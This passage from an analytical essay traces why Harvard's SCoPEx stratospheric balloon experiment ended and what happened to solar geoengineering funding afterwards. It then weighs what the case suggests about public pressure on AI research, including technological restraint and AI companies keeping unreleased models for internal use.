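In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's announcement of the ending, vice provosts Shaw and Stock wrote that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. But the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) wrote in its closing statement that the team had communicated an "intention to suspend" the project in late 2023. August is the better-supported date because Shaw and Stock took it from the committee's final report. Daniel Schrag, a Harvard professor who advised the university's wider geoengineering programme,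 said in early October that there was still no final decision on the project, according to MIT Technology Review's *Harvard has halted its long-planned* (2024).

On 18 March 2024 the committee published its final report and disbanded. The same day, Keutsch announced that he was "no longer pursuing the experiment". Shaw and Stock expected researchers to reuse the balloon platform for basic stratospheric science unrelated to solar geoengineering.

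The committee left three recommendations:

- Harvard and the team should decide on next steps openly, with clear criteria and decision points for any launch.
- Before any flight of the platform, the team should carry out thorough engagement with communities near the launch site, at least to the standard of the committee's framework.
- If Harvard or the team went on with solar geoengineering research, the university should set up a governance process for it again.

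The recommendation on flights covers any flight of the platform, with or without particles. In 2021, by contrast, the majority had been ready to let a particle-free flight go ahead without consulting the Saami. Read literally, the recommendation would apply even to the unrelated research for which Harvard now intended the equipment.

Shaw and Stock praised the committee's work as "a valuable model" for future experiments, but they did not promise another committee in their announcement. They said Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program would continue to study the science and engineering of solar geoengineering, as well as its governance and its political and social implications.

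### Why did it end?

Keutsch gave his reasons in an email quoted in Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. He felt it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues" in the field, which had grown and opened up new collaborations. He said he had learned important lessons about governance and engagement. He did not say why the new research ruled out the old experiment, or whether he would have continued if the Kiruna flight had gone ahead. When Calma asked about the project some months later, he thanked the committee and did not elaborate on why it had ended.

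Campaigners said that opposition had ended the project. The ETC Group (2024) called the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations, and Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) pointed to "years of international pressure". They had an interest in saying so, but people on the project's side partly agreed. Frumkin and Peng's *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* reported Keith as saying that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go forward. *Nature* cited an unnamed project leader as saying that the team had struggled with intense media attention and with the committee's calls for broad, formal engagement. That leader could have been Keith, so the two accounts may not be independent.

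Delay also weakened the project, but opponents caused only some of it. In 2019 the team thought it could be ready for a first flight in about six months. The pandemic and the problems with launch companies had little or nothing to do with protest. After March 2021 the main obstacle was engagement, and opponents were at least partly responsible for that delay. Jinnah and Dove attribute the cancellation to public engagement and "several technical issues", which they don't specify.

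Keith's departure fits the timing best, since the team suspended work within months of it. He had also been the more enthusiastic of the project's two leaders. Chicago let him hire ten faculty members for a programme that could cost as much as $100 million, and Gelles writes that academic energy in the field followed him there. But Keutsch was the principal investigator and could have carried on. Keith may well have left partly because SCoPEx was stuck, in which case his move was as much a result of the project's troubles as a cause of its end.

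Keutsch's own explanation is plausible. In 2019, well before the Swedish protests, Douglas MacMartin, a geoengineering researcher at Cornell, told Temple it wasn't obvious that an experiment like SCoPEx was the best use of the field's limited money. He thought researchers should first use models to find out which uncertainties mattered most. However, Keutsch did not move far from the subject. By August 2024 he was investigating whether calcium carbonate or diamond dust might work better than sulphur, with no field experiment planned. He gave up the outdoor work, the part that had attracted the protests and required public engagement.

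These causes most likely reinforced one another. The objections in 2021 stopped the flight and meant that any later one would take more time and effort, and by the time Keith left, the project had little momentum for Keutsch to sustain. Opposition was probably a major cause of the project's end, although nobody involved has shown that it was decisive. It is even less certain that SCoPEx would have released its particles without that opposition, since the Kiruna flight was only a first step towards doing so.

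## What does the case show about public pressure on AI research?

Two writers on AI used SCoPEx as a precedent before Harvard ended the project. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked whether a technology can stay unused when somebody stands to gain from it. The other, a researcher who had taken part in protests against AI, asked how much protest contributes. Little AI writing from 2025 or 2026 seems to discuss the case, so the comparison still rests mostly on what people knew in 2023.

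### A valuable technology left unused

Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) is part of a project on actors who could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. He estimated the direct cost of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country would gain only on the order of $10 billion a year.

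In Heninger's account, large countries don't use geoengineering because nobody has done enough research to show that the risks are small. Research is scarce because most climate scientists oppose it, which makes funding hard to get, and because environmental groups fight individual experiments. He described opposition at three levels, published papers, outdoor experiments and deployment, and argued that blocking one level prevents the next. Before 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year, but opponents continued to block outdoor experiments. Heninger concluded that preventing research can prevent deployment, and that human-level AI could likewise be feasible and remain unbuilt.

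Opposition explains the lack of experiments on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) better than it explains the lack of deployment. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Heninger's colleague Korzekwa (2023) thought it unclear who could capture the benefits, and called this the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation. He was also not surprised that nobody had deployed SAI yet, since it works within months or years and warming is not yet doing very much harm. Governments can therefore wait to deploy it. If that is why they haven't, more research would not have changed much so far.

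Heninger's premise about scientists may also need updating. In 2025 *New Scientist* invited nearly 800 contributors to the latest UN climate panel assessment to take an anonymous survey. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (October'2025)* (2025) reports that nearly half of the 120 who replied supported small outdoor experiments and a third opposed them. This is weak evidence because so few replied, and someone can accept a small test while opposing deployment. But some respondents avoided the field to protect their reputations, which fits Heninger's view that norms among scientists hold research back.

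### How much did the campaign change?

The protest researcher estimated that the campaign made SCoPEx's cancellation 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the Kiruna flight had a 40% chance of cancellation without the campaign, because of the pandemic, technical trouble or doubts at SSC, and an 85% chance with it, the effect would be 45 points.

The researcher originally subtracted from 100% instead, because the cancellation had happened. A reader objected that an event can happen without having been certain. In the example, the original method gives 60 points, which is 15 too many. It would also give 60 points if the campaign had made no difference and the chance had stayed at 40%. The researcher accepted the objection and changed the definition, but published only the differences, not the two probabilities behind each one.

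A campaign could have raised the chance of cancellation by 60 points only if that chance was 40% or less without it, and by 30 points only if it was 70% or less. Both conditions seem reasonable for the 2021 flight, because the team had a launch company and a date, and most of the advisory committee had not at first insisted on consultation. However, practical problems had stopped every earlier launch plan.

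The estimate rested on little evidence. The researcher spent two to four hours on each case and relied mainly on timing: the committee suspended the flight about a month after the Saami Council's letter. The account also dates that letter to February 2022, a year late. This is probably a slip, and correcting it doesn't change the argument, but accurate dates matter when the argument relies on timing. The later reporting on the committee's change of position is better evidence than anything in the original estimate.

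The timing also weakens the claim that campaigners stopped SPICE, the other geoengineering project that the researcher examined. SPICE's British organisers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon. They announced the test in mid-September 2011 and postponed it on the 26th. The ETC Group published its open letter against SPICE later that day, so the letter cannot have caused the postponement, although the organisers acted partly because they expected opposition. Several engineers on the project had also applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon, and Matthew Watson, the principal scientist, gave this conflict of interest as the reason for the cancellation in 2012. The researcher put the effect of protest at only 10 to 30 points.

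The larger difficulty for SCoPEx is that the estimate of 30 to 60 points, made before Harvard abandoned the project, fits the Kiruna flight much better than the particle release. If half of all successful platform tests would have led to a release, whatever the campaigners did later, then the campaign in the invented example lowers the chance of a release from 30% to 7.5%, an effect of 22.5 points instead of 45. The effect on solar geoengineering research as a whole could be smaller still, or negative if the work moved elsewhere.

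### From a balloon to a data centre

SCoPEx was a university project, and the protest researcher conceded that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily. He or she inferred that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research. SCoPEx also had no investors waiting for a return. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering, and pointed to the $10 billion Microsoft had recently invested in OpenAI.

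When a reader pointed out how much AI companies could spend on lobbying, the protest researcher replied that protest had also influenced richer industries. By 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new genetically modified crops, despite heavy promotional spending by biotechnology companies. Germany phased out nuclear power even though a 2010 decision to extend the lives of its plants had offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits.

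These cases are better precedents for AI than SCoPEx, and they show that well-funded industries don't always get their way. But the main lobbying figure for crops, over $140 million between 1998 and 2003, is for the United States, where the industry largely succeeded. Germany's final reversal followed the Fukushima disaster. In both cases governments overruled the companies. Restraint in one region also may not be enough for AI. Korzekwa warned that even the restraint achieved against nuclear power could be inadequate, because two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

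Neither Heninger nor the protest researcher considers the launch site, though it may have been the campaigners' greatest advantage. The team depended on SSC, which had little to lose by withdrawing from one summer flight. AI companies also depend on outsiders for chips and electricity, but those suppliers would lose much more by refusing. Governments have more leverage. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them less than three weeks later. So an outside body can stop an AI company, but campaigners would have to persuade a government, which they did not need to do in Sweden.

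Opponents of AI research would also have to know what to object to. Harvard announced its flight six months ahead. Korzekwa noted that anyone building a nuclear plant soon attracts attention, while a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). These unreleased models weaken Heninger's chain from research to deployment, which he proposed before they existed. A country needs many aircraft and years of visible flights to deploy stratospheric aerosol injection. An AI company can use a model in its own research without releasing it, so a campaign that blocks the release may leave the research untouched.

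AI research is also much further along than geoengineering research was. The norm against geoengineering worked by making a subject taboo among a small group of scientists, and Korzekwa doubted that this would work in a field where many people had already built their careers. But SCoPEx is closer to AI than most of the alternatives in one respect, which is that its opponents had no disaster to point to. Opponents of nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima, and opponents of ozone-damaging chemicals eventually had the ozone hole. SCoPEx's opponents still attracted wide attention, partly because journalists could tell a story about Indigenous people resisting a rich American university backed by Bill Gates. The protest researcher's lesson, that campaigners can mobilise people against a catastrophe that has not happened, seems to apply to AI better than any estimate of how often they win.

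No government feared that cancelling SCoPEx would put it behind a rival. That may not remain true of solar geoengineering. Horton (2025) argued in *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* that the United States and China would be decisive for any large deployment, and Lazard (2026) wrote in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be looking for a strategic edge. The protest researcher's figures suggest that rivalry matters. Sweden and Kazakhstan both gave up nuclear weapons, but the researcher estimated the effect of protest at only 1 to 15 points in Sweden and 5 to 15 in Kazakhstan. The estimate was higher, 20 to 40 points, for President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, which changed American policy without ending the weapons programme.

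### Did the restraint last?

SCoPEx stayed cancelled, but the field around it grew. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), published by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, reports that new funding for solar geoengineering almost tripled between 2024 and 2025. The awards it lists for 2025 total about €127 million, roughly 60% of it from public agencies. Some of that money will last until 2028, so activity has grown more slowly than awards. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) also found a dramatic increase in funding since 2020, though fewer than half of the payments it identified had a known value. Both organisations are critics of the technology, but the largest awards are public knowledge.

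The publicly funded work still looks restrained. The British government's research agency ARIA has a £57 million programme on cooling the climate, and five of its 22 teams work on SAI. The largest of the five, at Cambridge, has £5.5 million to study candidate particles until 2028. It will take materials up on balloons and aircraft, but Chalmin reports that it will not release them into the stratosphere. Another award pays Cornell University to work out on paper how small a useful release could be. British scientists also had SPICE to learn from, so SCoPEx does not fully explain this caution.

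The initiative Keith founded at the University of Chicago received $5 million in May 2025 from the Quadrature Climate Foundation, which is financed by a hedge fund. The grant, which Harvard researchers share in, covers delivery aircraft and models of how particles form in an aircraft's wake. This work overlaps with what SCoPEx was meant to study but does not use its balloon.

Private companies have been less cautious. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons over Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for its flights. After Mexico announced a ban, the company moved to Nevada and California. It told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons in total, and it was still launching balloons in February 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.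 The reported total is roughly fifty times the mass of the largest plume that SCoPEx planned.

Still, it is a tiny business. Green Prophet reported revenue of $9,414 in one month against spending of $40,135, and in December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

Stardust, a US-Israeli company founded in 2023, is a more serious successor. Young (2026) reported in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that it has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. It planned to start releasing particles from aircraft at an altitude of about 18 km in 2026. SRM360, a website that tracks the field, lists the status, dates and location of Stardust's outdoor work as undisclosed. In 2026, after years of secrecy, the company published details of its particles. One of the two materials is calcium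 carbonate, which the Harvard team had planned to release. In a message circulated that April by Geoengineering News (2026) in *Update from Stardust*, the company proposed replacing the question of whether anyone should research the technology with the question of what a safe version would look like.

Very little of this is clearly displacement. Keith's move to Chicago comes closest, but he had several reasons to go. Nothing suggests that Make Sunsets or Stardust took over Harvard's staff, money or equipment, and the Harvard team had discussed calcium carbonate openly for years. Much of the growth would probably have happened anyway. Talati attributes the wider interest to worsening climate impacts, inadequate emissions cuts and volatile politics, and the US National Academies were already calling for a large research programme when SSC cancelled the flight.

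Other cancellations have not deterred funders either. Alameda stopped the cloud brightening test after it had run for 20 minutes in total. The head of one foundation that supports such research then said its funding would "not be affected", according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won't Stop Rich Donors from Trying*.

Talati also observed that public experiments have met strong opposition while similar work advances in less visible settings. This can happen even if no work moves out of public view, because campaigners can only stop what they know about. The most open researchers therefore face the most pressure. AI companies could likewise have a reason to be less open if protests concentrate on the models they release. According to Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating in November 2026 whether to keep future frontier models for internal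 use only. They were reportedly worried about safety rather than protest, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.
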